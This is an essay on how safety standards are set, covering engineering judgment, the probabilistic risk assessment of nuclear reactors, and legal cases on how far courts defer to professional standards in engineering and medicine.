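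Walter Vincenti spent decades as an aeronautical engineer before becoming a historian of technology. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), he used case studies from aviation to examine how engineering knowledge grows. One was a series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. They systematically varied blade shape, air speed and rotation speed to find out which propellers performed best. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) reports that engineers still use this approach.

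Vincenti thought that practice usually comes before theory. He discussed an especially clear example, the Britannia Bridge in Wales, in *What Engineers Know*, an Invention & Technology interview from about 1997. In the late 1840s Robert Stephenson had to get a railway across the Menai Strait. British engineers considered suspension bridges too flexible for trains, and an arch would have obstructed the masts of the Royal Navy's ships. Stephenson decided to run the trains through two iron tubes with unsupported spans of 450 feet.

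He and his colleagues William Fairbairn and Eaton Hodgkinson had no theory for such a structure, so they ran tests. They found that the main danger was buckling in the thin plates at the top of the tube, where the load squeezed them. Nobody had studied this problem before. Vincenti described their approach using the psychologist Donald Campbell's phrase "blind variation and selective retention", which means that engineers try things without being able to foresee the results, then keep what works. The bridge was not a very successful model, because it used too much material and was poorly ventilated. But engineers used what its builders had learned about buckling to design cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft.

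Even good theory needs checking against a real object. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001), Vincenti recounted how, as a researcher, he helped test two triangular wings after a new theory suggested that changing their cross-section could reduce drag. The measured drag of the two wings did not compare as the theory had predicted.

These cases support the view that engineers can learn things from practical experience before any theory covers them. But they don't show that this knowledge has to stay in engineers' heads, since other engineers could write down and reuse much of what the bridge and propeller tests revealed.

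### Peck's observational method

Ralph Peck, an American soil engineer, turned learning by experience into a procedure for use during construction. Engineers never know exactly what is in the ground, however many boreholes they drill. If they fix the whole design in advance, they can assume the worst and probably waste money, or assume something milder and take a chance. The observational method lets them change the design as they see how the ground and the structure behave. Peck set it out in a lecture, *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics* (1969), as eight steps:

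1. Explore the site enough to learn the general nature, pattern and properties of the ground.
2. Assess the most probable conditions and the most unfavourable conceivable departures from them.
3. Base the design on the most probable conditions.
4. Choose what to measure during construction and calculate the values to expect.
5. Calculate the same values for the most unfavourable conditions.
6. Decide in advance what to do about every significant departure that anyone can foresee.
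7. Take the measurements and evaluate the actual conditions.
8. Change the design to suit them.

Suppose a contractor is digging a deep basement beside an old building, and the engineers decide that the basement wall can safely move 30 millimetres. They expect it to move 12 millimetres in the most likely ground conditions and 45 in the worst. The contractor keeps extra steel props on site and needs three days to install them. If the wall could move 2 millimetres a day in the worst conditions, it would move another 6 before the props were in place, so the engineers have to act by the time it has moved 24 millimetres. If their instruments can be wrong by 1 millimetre, they should act at 23. But if the wall could move 10 millimetres a day, it could move the full 30 millimetres in the three days needed to install the props, and the engineers would need another method.

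Engineers need judgment to choose the figures, though the arithmetic that follows is easy. They have to imagine the worst ground conditions, decide how much movement the old building can tolerate and pick the measurements that would reveal trouble. *The Observational Method*, a June 2026 paper by O'Brien, Liew and colleagues, lists ten factors to consider when setting the limits, most of which depend on the particular site and structure. The European code for ground engineering has explicitly allowed the observational method since 2004. The code requires engineers to show "an acceptable probability" that the structure will stay within its limits, but the clause reproduced in the paper gives no figure for that probability.

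O'Brien and colleagues, who work for an engineering consultancy, recommend Peck's list as a checklist but advise against basing the first design on the most probable conditions. A soil specialist, a structural engineer, the building's owner and the contractor may disagree about what is most probable, and not only for technical reasons. A more cautious first design is safer and usually ends up cheaper, because the team can relax it in planned stages as the measurements come in.

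The method works only if trouble develops slowly enough for someone to respond. At Limehouse Basin in London, engineers found from a trial that a temporary wall might fail within seven days, which was too soon to put a remedy in place. Engineers ruled the method out for some tunnels at Heathrow Airport because the lining could collapse suddenly.

A third case, also at Heathrow, is less favourable to judgment. Tunnelling caused serious cracks in a multi-storey car park after the ground had moved only 5 to 10 millimetres. Two similar-looking car parks nearby had more movement but no significant damage. The one that cracked had stiff columns, cast in one piece with isolated foundations and the first-floor slab, which made it unusually sensitive to small sideways movements. The engineers did not anticipate this sensitivity. Details missing from a general rule can therefore matter a great deal,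 but experienced people can also overlook them.

### The argument in premises

The practitioners' case comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Real designs differ from the cases that formulas and codes assume.
2. Experienced practitioners notice many of the differences that matter, including some they cannot fully describe.
3. Failures and near misses correct practitioners' sense of how much margin is enough.
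4. Therefore, that sense contains information about safety that is not in any formula.

The claim that real designs differ from the textbook is hard to dispute. There is decent evidence that practitioners notice important differences, though the cracked car park shows that they don't always. The claim about correction matters most, because without it an engineer could be good at spotting unusual features and still not know how much extra strength they require.

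If the premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable but modest. It suggests that a regulator who replaced engineers' judgment with a formula would lose something, and might not notice until an unusual case came up. But information can be useful without being accurate enough to settle a question, and the conclusion doesn't show that engineers should decide how much danger other people live with. It doesn't rule out using probabilities either, since NASA's engineers put expert opinion into their calculations for old pressure vessels.

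### Can experience teach anyone about rare failures?

The most serious objection is that skill at building things is different from skill at estimating how often they will fail. Collins's laser builders learned whether their laser worked each time they switched it on, whereas a structural engineer may never learn whether an estimate of how often a structure will fail was right.

A record without failures is very weak evidence that an engineer's safety margins are right. An engineer might design 200 ordinary buildings over a career, each with about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failing within 50 years under the European target. If the failures are independent, the chance that none of the 200 fails is about 98.6 percent. If the engineer's judgment is poor and each building is ten times as likely to fail, that chance is still about 87 percent.

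Defenders of judgment can reply that the profession has much more experience than any of its members. Among 100,000 such buildings, the lower probability would mean about 7 failures and the higher one about 71. A profession that investigates its failures could notice the difference and pass on the lesson through codes, teachers and senior colleagues. This is a good reply for ordinary buildings, but it depends on there being many similar structures and on someone compiling records of their failures.

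Near misses can provide some of the missing feedback. In a separate chapter on deaths involving computers, MacKenzie cites evidence that independent reporting systems can by themselves make technology safer, especially if they cover incidents as well as accidents and let people report in confidence without being blamed. Civil aviation has such a system.

Engineers can also reply that they seldom have to estimate the probability of a rare failure directly. Under Peck's method, they predict how far a wall will move and can check the prediction within days. But this helps only with failures that give some warning. It also doesn't establish how accurate engineers' predictions are, which researchers have tested directly.

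### Checking what nobody can state

Critics also argue that nobody can check a judgment if the reasons for it cannot be stated. If an engineer simply feels that a margin is too thin, an outsider has no written reasoning to check for errors.

In *A Plea for Judgment*, Davis (2011), a philosopher who works on professional ethics, defines judgment as the disposition, including the ability, to act as competent members of a discipline act. In Davis's account, judgment belongs to a person and no database or algorithm can replace it, but other people can still evaluate it. They can look at results where those are clear, as with a weather forecaster. They can ask for reasons, and trust someone who gives many relevant ones more than someone who gives few or none. They can also consider the person's training and preparation. An engineer who has walked a bridge and crawled among its girders deserves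 more trust on its safety than one who hasn't.

The public cannot assess most engineering this way. According to Davis, people instead decide whether a discipline as a whole produces reliable results, then let the discipline identify its competent members through degrees, references and sometimes licences. People can withdraw this trust, and a discipline that stops earning it may be discredited, as alchemy and phrenology were.

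Davis shows that engineers can be held accountable for their judgment even when nobody can write it out in full. But most of the checks on judgment apply to the person or the profession, and a regulator usually needs to know about a particular margin. Davis accepts that two equally skilled engineers may choose different designs for a skyscraper without either making a mistake. If one wants a safety factor of 1.5 and the other wants 2, their qualifications won't settle which to use. The checks also aren't very independent, since members of the discipline typically write the licensing exams and decide the right answers.

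A more direct way to check unstated knowledge is to test what people can do with it. A wine taster who cannot explain how to identify a grape can still take a blind test. Engineers can likewise record their predictions before construction starts and compare them with the measurements, as Peck's method requires. An outsider can then judge the predictions without following the reasoning behind them. But nobody can test one engineer this way on a failure that might happen once in 14,000 buildings, so the two objections are both strongest for rare failures.

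Engineering schools have only recently begun to treat judgment as something they must formally teach. Since the 2019–2020 cycle, ABET, which accredits engineering degrees in the United States, has required graduates to be able to "use engineering judgment to draw conclusions". Francis and colleagues, writing in *Studies in Engineering Education*, found that teachers and practitioners had few practical frameworks for developing or assessing this ability. They also found that little research had appeared in the decade after Davis called for more attention to it.

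## The case for stating failure probabilities

Engineers learn least from experience about rare failures, and the worst accident at a nuclear power plant, a core meltdown, is very rare. By 1975 America's commercial water-cooled reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years without one. Their builders had given them large safety margins, but engineers couldn't tell from this record whether the margins were large enough or even in the right places.

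People who want engineers to state failure probabilities argue that a safety margin alone doesn't show how likely failure is. Engineers can't use the safety factors of two parts to work out how often both will fail on the same day, or add up the factors of a thousand pipes, pumps and valves to get the safety of a plant. An owner may therefore spend heavily on strengthening a pipe that was unlikely to burst, while ignoring a cheap valve that is much more likely to cause a disaster. Nuclear power is a good test of this argument because engineers have analysed the same reactors using both safety margins and failure probabilities.

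### How regulators first licensed reactors

In 1950 a federal committee on reactor safety said it would worry less if someone could show that a reactor disaster was a one-in-a-million event, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. General Electric, which ran the government's reactors at Hanford in Washington State, tried to estimate such probabilities but had too little operating experience and computing power. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the most harm a major accident might do, but paid little attention to how likely such an accident was.

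So regulators licensed the first commercial plants without probabilities. They relied on design-basis accidents, a list of accidents that a plant must be able to survive. Engineers checked the design against each accident in four steps:

1. They chose an accident that they considered both serious and credible. The most important was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water.
2. They made pessimistic assumptions, for example that the plant would lose its outside electricity at the same moment and that one component of the emergency cooling would also fail.
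3. They calculated what would happen to the fuel, which goes on producing heat after the nuclear chain reaction stops.
4. They passed the design if the fuel stayed below a set temperature and any release of radiation stayed within limits.

A plant that survived every accident on the list counted as safe enough. This was a sensible way to work with little data, and it gave designers a clear target. But calling an accident "credible" involved a judgment about probability that nobody had to state. The method also usually allowed for only one extra failure, however likely a second might be. And it was easy to assume that a plant able to survive the biggest break could cope with anything smaller.

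### How event trees and fault trees work

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission had Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, lead a study of how likely reactor accidents were. Sixty people worked on it over three years, and it cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator in 1975 and published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study*, that year.

The team had no meltdowns to count, so it used two kinds of diagram to break each possible accident into smaller failures that had happened before. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows the accident forwards in time. It splits at each safety system into one branch for success and one for failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to its possible causes. It joins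 causes with "or" if any one of them is enough to produce the failure, and with "and" if they must occur together.

Here is a small example, adapted from one in the study. Emergency cooling needs alternating current (AC) to drive the pumps and direct current (DC) to run the controls. Suppose the DC supply fails one time in a thousand. The AC supply fails only if the grid is down and the plant's own diesel generators don't work. If the grid is down 5 percent of the time when the plant needs it, and the generators fail 2 percent of the time, the fault tree gives

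$P(\text{AC fails}) = 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$

$P(\text{power fails}) \approx 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002$.

The event tree starts with a large pipe break, which Rasmussen's team expected about once in 10,000 years of running a reactor. The chance of a break followed by a loss of power is then $0.0001 \times 0.002$, or one in five million per year.

This multiplication is valid only if the grid and the generators fail independently. Suppose a tenth of grid failures come from floods that also disable the generators. The AC supply then fails with probability $0.05 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.02)$, or about 0.006, and the chance of losing power rises from 0.002 to about 0.007. Engineers call the loss of both systems to one event a common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team found a real dependency of this kind at a site where two reactors shared a backup generator. When the grid failed, the generator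 could supply only one reactor, so a backup water supply at the other was nearly four times as likely to fail.

### What the Reactor Safety Study found

The team analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The large pipe break, which had been central to licensing, contributed little of this. At Surry, the central estimates for pipe breaks were as follows:

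| Size of break | Breaks per million reactor-years | Resulting core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

Emergency cooling failed in 2 or 3 percent of cases whatever the size of the break. But the smallest breaks were ten times as common as the largest, so they caused about seven times as many meltdowns. An engineer who looked only at how violent each accident was would have ranked the largest breaks as more dangerous.

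At Peach Bottom, which has a different type of reactor, pipe breaks of any size hardly mattered. Most of the danger came from transients, which are upsets that require the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of power from the grid. Reactors had about ten shutdowns a year, and the team estimated that the systems for removing heat afterwards would fail fewer than two times in a million shutdowns. That still meant nearly two meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years.

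The analysis also found a cheap way to make Surry safer. Two valves in a row separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from emergency pipes designed for 600. If one valve stuck open, nobody would notice, and if the other then ruptured, the emergency pipes would almost certainly burst outside the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. Radioactivity would then have a direct path to the open air. The team put the chance of this at four in a million per year, which made it the main source of very large releases. Testing the valves every month would make it about 20 times less likely. This is strong evidence for stating probabilities, because thicker pipes elsewhere would not have reduced this risk. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) noted in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the problem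 had by then been dealt with at the affected reactors.

### Three Mile Island

The Lewis group, which the NRC had appointed to review Rasmussen's study, thought the agency had been slow to act on the broader findings. The group wrote in September 1978 that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave enough priority to transients, small leaks and human error.

All three occurred together six months later, on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened and failed to close, so cooling water leaked out as it would through a small broken pipe. Misleading instruments led the operators to believe that the reactor had too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although no large pipe had broken.

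The Three Mile Island accident supported the team's ranking of the dangers, even though the plant wasn't one it had analysed. The accident also fitted the team's conclusion that most core melts would do little harm to the public, since the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped. It fitted less well with the estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. If American reactors had run for roughly 400 years in total by then, that rate would have meant a 2 percent chance of a meltdown. At five times that rate, the top of the team's stated range, the chance would have been about 10 percent. One accident isn't enough to determine the true rate, but it is a reason to trust the team's ranking of the dangers more than its estimate of the overall meltdown rate.

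### The engineers' reply

Engineers who prefer margins can reply that the probabilities also rest on judgment. The plausible range for a component's failure rate often spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and many of the rates came from other industries. Where there were no records, the team had to rely on models and opinion.

Lewis and colleagues gave an alarming example. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to enter the core. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion, or $10^{-12}$. If instead one rod's failure means that all three fail 1 percent of the time, the chance is one in a million, or $10^{-6}$. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

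$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$.

An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, some 500 times higher. Nothing about control rods justified choosing one kind of average over the other. The reviewers wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

But they did not object to expert opinion as such. They pointed out that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities and agree remarkably well with the results over time. They worried more about events with no track record at all, such as the bursting of a reactor's main steel vessel. The team estimated the chance of this at one in ten million per year, which is far too low to confirm by testing.

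Overall, the reviewers considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure its error ranges were much too narrow. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right even if no one could measure whether they were.

Science Applications, a company that had worked on the original study, defended it in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. The company accepted that the study's error ranges were too small by a factor of 13, but argued that its average results were probably 12 times too pessimistic. If that is true of core melts, the accident at Three Mile Island was extremely unlikely.

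Failures that nobody has listed are a harder problem because they are not assigned a probability. Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove its list of accidents was complete, and it left out sabotage because it could not estimate the odds convincingly. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once, but the study did not present fire as an important cause of accidents.

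The team did add an analysis of the fire, which gave it a one in 300 chance of melting the core. Four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because they had used up their shared supply of compressed air, but the analysis treated the failure as random, which implied that they could easily have failed much sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

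A physical margin can help even when nobody has foreseen the cause of an accident. The containment building at Three Mile Island worked although its designers hadn't planned for that chain of events. This is a good reason to keep margins, but it doesn't show that engineers can manage without probabilities. Like a fault tree, a list of design-basis accidents can be incomplete and relies on the judgment of the engineers who draw it up. With a fault tree, critics can at least find the questionable step, as Lewis and colleagues did with the control rods.

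A stated probability can also mislead people who don't see how it was calculated. The study's summary put the chance that any of 100 reactors would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. Its graphs included only deaths soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer. Lewis and colleagues thought the summary described the report poorly and didn't stress the uncertainty enough. The NRC disowned the summary in January 1979. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the agency as saying it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

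### How the NRC combines probabilities and margins

The NRC eventually kept both approaches. In 1986 it adopted safety goals, one of which is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Travers (1999), who ran the agency's staff, confirmed in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the agency meant these goals to define "how safe is safe enough". Travers wanted safety decisions to take account of wrong data, wrong models and accidents missing from the analysis, and listed safety margins and defence in depth (several layers of protection) as ways to deal with uncertainty.

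Suppose a nuclear plant's owner wants permission to keep running for 14 days, instead of 3, while an emergency generator is out of service. Under guidance the NRC first issued in 1998, the owner calculates how much this would raise the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC regards an increase of less than one in a million as very small, and would not normally consider a request that raises the chance by more than one in 100,000. Even if the increase is very small, the change must also comply with the existing rules or qualify for an exemption, preserve defence in depth and leave sufficient safety margins, and the owner must monitor what happens afterwards.

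Professional judgment also shapes the rules for the calculation. NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, a web page updated in 2025, describes how owners can follow a committee's consensus standard, published jointly by ASME and the American Nuclear Society, and then have independent experts review the analysis. NRC staff can then concentrate on the main assumptions and the problems the reviewers found. The legal test for a reactor is "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC decided in 1990 that it didn't need a general definition of this term, numerical or otherwise.

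In 2026 the NRC gave probabilities a larger role in licensing new reactors. Its new rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. They apply to any type of reactor, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that designers can use risk analyses to determine the safety requirements. The new rules are optional, and the older, more prescriptive ones, Parts 50 and 52, remain available, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Owners of operating plants have mostly used risk analysis voluntarily, to support requests like the one about the generator.

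Part 53 covers designs such as molten-salt and gas-cooled reactors, which have much less operating history than the water-cooled plants that Rasmussen's team studied. In its trial guidance for such reactors, the NRC tells analysts to use a plant's own operating experience if it exists. If it doesn't, they have to depend more on models, data from other equipment and expert opinion. Lewis and colleagues found many of the 1975 study's weaknesses in these areas.

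## The case for public authority over professional standards

People who want the public to have authority over safety standards argue that "safe enough" is partly a question of value. The owner of a nuclear plant can calculate how much danger is added by running it for two weeks without an emergency generator, but can't calculate whether the extra electricity is worth that danger. Engineers know best how often a generator fails, but in this view their skill gives them no special authority over how much danger the plant's neighbours should live with in exchange for cheaper power.

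### How value judgments disappear into safety margins

Suppose a code committee considers raising the safety factor for a class of pressure vessel. Its members estimate that thicker walls would cost buyers $50 million a year and prevent two deaths a year, or $25 million per death prevented. The committee may be the best group in the country to make those estimates, but whether $25 million is too much to spend to prevent a death is a value judgment. A manufacturer and a mechanic who works beside the vessel could disagree about it without either making a technical mistake.

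If the committee votes against the change, the factor in the code stays at, say, 3.5. Outsiders can see that number and the vessels built to it, but not the $25 million, which the members may never have calculated. Someone who would have spent the money can't challenge a trade-off that nobody wrote down, so the easiest objection is that the vessels are weaker than the committee thinks. A disagreement about values then becomes a dispute about steel and welds, which new test results may not settle.

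Fischhoff and colleagues concluded in 1980 that there is no value-free way to choose between risky options, and that people who look for an "objective method" may stop noticing the value judgments they are making. They thought debates became much clearer when participants tried to separate facts from values, but warned that a clean separation is often impossible because people's values affect which facts they look for and how they interpret them.

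Values can enter a risk assessment through the choice of question, before anyone calculates anything. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* (1996) describes a dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, a city of about 40,000 people, mostly low-income African Americans. Chester already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several other hazardous sites when a company proposed a plant to clean contaminated soil. The state's environmental agency planned to estimate how much the new plant's emissions would add to local health risks. The residents' representatives objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution. The EPA's regional office then agreed to study all of Chester's pollution together, including how the hazards interacted and how the city compared with richer places nearby. Even with a perfect estimate of the new plant's added risk, the state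 would have told the residents little about what they wanted to know.

A hidden trade-off is objectionable even if it is wise, because the people who bear the risk can't agree to it or vote against it. Committees might reply that much of their knowledge is tacit. That is a fair reason for not fully explaining a judgment about how a weld is likely to behave, but a much weaker one for leaving out cost, because a committee that rejects thicker walls as too expensive can say so in a sentence.

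### An industry's custom in court

Courts have to decide how much weight to give an industry's own standards when someone sues over a loss. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges north from Norfolk, Virginia, when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Each tug lost the last barge in its tow. The evening before, the government weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of fresh to strong winds, but neither tug had a working radio. The radios on board belonged to the masters, and the owner neither supplied nor checked them. Four other tows had already taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater after an earlier, milder forecast.

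In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand, writing for the appeal court, accepted that tug companies did not generally supply radios but still held the tugs liable for lacking them. A radio cost little and was reasonably reliable, and a tug with half a mile of barges behind it could hardly manoeuvre once a storm arrived. Hand thought common practice was usually a good guide to what is prudent, but not the final test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

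The decision involved less overruling of experts than this language suggests, because the court in effect backed careful practitioners against a less careful employer. Hand found no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not. According to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a summary of the trial, a witness for the tugs' side testified that 90 percent of coastal tugs carried them. Both accounts can be true if crews owned most of the sets, since Hand noted that only one company supplied radios to its tugs. Hand also relied heavily on the masters of the four sheltering tows, whom the opinion treats as impartial experts because they had decided to shelter before anyone knew how bad the storm would be.

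American courts have nevertheless used the principle widely. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* indexes later citations up to 2023. It includes a federal ruling that even formal industry standards do not settle whether someone was negligent, so an American firm can follow its industry's standard and still lose in court.

### English doctors and their patients

English courts gave doctors much more authority over their own standards. *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) concerned a psychiatric patient who broke bones in his hip during electroconvulsive therapy, which sends a current through the brain and causes a seizure. As PolyU's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* explains, he complained that the doctor had not given him a relaxant drug, restrained him or warned him of the risks. Doctors disagreed about relaxants. According to E-lawresources' *Bolam v Friern Hospital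 Management Committee*, the drugs carried a very small risk of death, and treatment without them carried a small risk of fractures.

The judge told the jury to compare the doctor with an ordinary skilled doctor, because ordinary people lack a doctor's skill. MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* quotes the resulting rule that a doctor is not negligent if the practice is one "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". The jury found for the hospital.

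The *Bolam* rule let doctors decide how to weigh fractures against deaths. Suppose relaxants would spare 50 patients a broken bone for every patient they killed. Doctors can estimate both numbers, but nothing in medicine shows how many broken bones are as bad as a death. Under the rule, a doctor could give or withhold relaxants if a responsible group of doctors supported that choice, and the patient's own view of the trade-off didn't matter.

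Forty years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, added a condition in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (Browne-Wilkinson, 1997). Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho had suffered catastrophic brain damage in a London hospital in January 1984, after his breathing failed and his heart stopped. A doctor had negligently failed to come when a nurse called. The hospital argued that this made no difference, because a competent doctor who came might reasonably have decided against putting a tube into the boy's windpipe, the one step that would have saved him. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether that would have been reasonable.

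The Lords held that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion if it has no logical basis, but the hospital won. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* explains that the hospital's expert thought the boy's symptoms suggested only a small risk of total respiratory failure, too small to justify such an invasive procedure, and the court could not call this illogical. The Lords expected most expert opinion to pass the test, according to the judgment quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. A judge can use the test to reject the opinion of experts who ignore a risk, but it is much less useful against experts who consider the risk and give it little weight.

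In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court gave patients a larger role. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was just over five feet tall. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and in 9 to 10 percent of their vaginal births the baby's shoulders get stuck (shoulder dystocia). Kerr and Reed (2015) report that her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about this risk, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. Her son's shoulder got stuck during his birth in 1999. He was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

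McLellan agreed that 9 to 10 percent was a high risk, but regarded the risk of serious harm to the baby as very small. Fewer than 0.1 percent of babies with shoulder dystocia suffer cerebral palsy or death because the umbilical cord gets trapped. The chance for a diabetic mother's baby was therefore at most about

$0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$,

or one in 10,000. The mother was in danger too, since 11 percent of women bleed heavily after shoulder dystocia. A doctor and a patient could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether to choose a caesarean.

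McLellan had also set a safety margin that her patient couldn't see. Doctors usually offered diabetic women a caesarean if they expected the baby to weigh 4.5 kilograms, and McLellan had lowered this to 4 because Montgomery was small. From a scan she predicted 3.9 kilograms at 38 weeks. She knew such estimates could be wrong by 10 percent either way, but ignored this because allowing for it would have meant operating on "virtually all diabetics". She also planned the birth for five days after the date she had used for the estimate, and later accepted that the correct date would have put the estimate above her own limit. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. Using the wrong date was a mistake, but ignoring the 10 percent was a judgment about how many unnecessary operations would be worth one avoided injury.

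The Scottish courts applied the *Bolam* rule and found for the health board because its experts considered McLellan's silence reasonable. The Supreme Court reversed this. PNBA's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a summary from a barristers' association, explains that the justices treated disclosure of risk as a matter of patient autonomy, to be decided by courts rather than experts. A doctor must take reasonable care to tell a patient about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant. Legal Action Group's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* notes that the duty also covers reasonable alternative treatments. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court returned part of this authority to the profession. Doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, under the *Bolam* rule, and must then explain them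 and their risks.

### Good practice as evidence

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, relies on professional standards but doesn't treat them as final. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which generally means reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE usually starts by asking whether the employer has followed "relevant good practice" rather than asking for that calculation. Relevant good practice means standards that HSE recognizes as satisfying the law when employers apply them properly to the right kind of case.

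Some of these standards are HSE's own codes and guidance, and many others come from industry and professional bodies. Employers who follow them have good evidence that they have met the duty. But HSE can ask for more if the hazard is unusual or the practice is out of date, and a court makes the final decision. Engineers still write much of the content, but a public body decides whether it is good enough.

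American regulators gave up some of that control when they wrote the 1968 pressure-vessel code into the air-tank rule. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog criticizes a similar step in medicine, arguing that judges make the doctor the final decision-maker when they treat the doctors' professional code as a full statement of the law. HSE can recognize a newer standard without waiting for new legislation. Its vocabulary also leaves room for change. Fischhoff noted that HSE called a risk "tolerable" if people accepted it for the time being, until a better trade-off came along.

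### The professions' reply

Judges and juries usually look at a safety decision only after it has gone wrong. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A court also sees the patient who was harmed but not the thousands who did well under the same rule.

Syfert lists a Vermont decision that cited Hand's opinion together with *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a case that many doctors would regard as a warning. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40 for glaucoma, which affected about one in 25,000 of them. Because the test was cheap and harmless, the Washington Supreme Court held two doctors negligent for not testing a young woman earlier. But if the test gave a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people, doctors who tested 25,000 young patients would find about one case and alarm about 250 others, some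 of whom would have further tests or treatment they didn't need.

The public also has good reasons to delegate. Fischhoff wants citizens' values to govern but doesn't want citizens to judge each technology, because people who had to form an opinion on every problem would have no time to think carefully about any of them. If a plant needed its neighbours' consent, they could also demand far more compensation than they would normally consider fair. And people may not have settled views on an unfamiliar risk. Fischhoff and colleagues warned that their answers can then depend on the wording of the question. A committee that has dealt with the same kind of risk for decades has at least had longer to think about it.

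Open dispute could also make safety worse. McLellan believed that if doctors mentioned shoulder dystocia, every diabetic patient would ask for a caesarean, and that this would not be in mothers' interests. An expert witness for the hospital made a similar prediction. Engineers who expect to see their minutes in a lawsuit may record less, or keep a poor rule because changing it would look like an admission. Confidential reporting of near misses, as in aviation, could decline too.

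The problem of hindsight is mainly a reason to set standards before an accident, which a legislature can do as well as a profession. The case for delegation is strong where engineers are working out details, but much weaker where they are choosing the goal. The danger of open dispute varies from case to case, so claims about it need evidence. McLellan's prediction about caesareans, for instance, weakens the case for professional authority as much as it supports it, because if nearly every informed patient would have chosen differently from the doctor, the doctor was not acting on the patients' values.

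### Seeing, contesting and deciding

Critics of professional authority often treat three demands as one: to see the reasoning behind a standard, to contest it, and to decide what it should be. A profession can grant one without the others. ASME, for example, invites comments on its rules but need not explain the rules, so outsiders can contest a rule without fully knowing the reasons for it.

The demand to see the reasoning is the hardest to refuse, because none of the professions' arguments gives a general reason for hiding trade-offs. Some details must stay secret, such as those that would help a saboteur. AI developers also withhold some evidence from their public risk reviews. An independent reviewer who promises confidentiality can sometimes check such material on the public's behalf.

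Outsiders who want to contest a standard need someone who can make the experts justify it. *Bolitho* gave judges a modest version of that power over medical opinion. Outsiders usually also need their own experts, which favours those who can afford them.

Letting people decide for themselves which risks to accept is harder in engineering than in medicine. Montgomery could have chosen a caesarean without imposing one on anybody else. A town can't build a separate dam for each resident, so somebody has to choose for everyone, including those who would have chosen differently.

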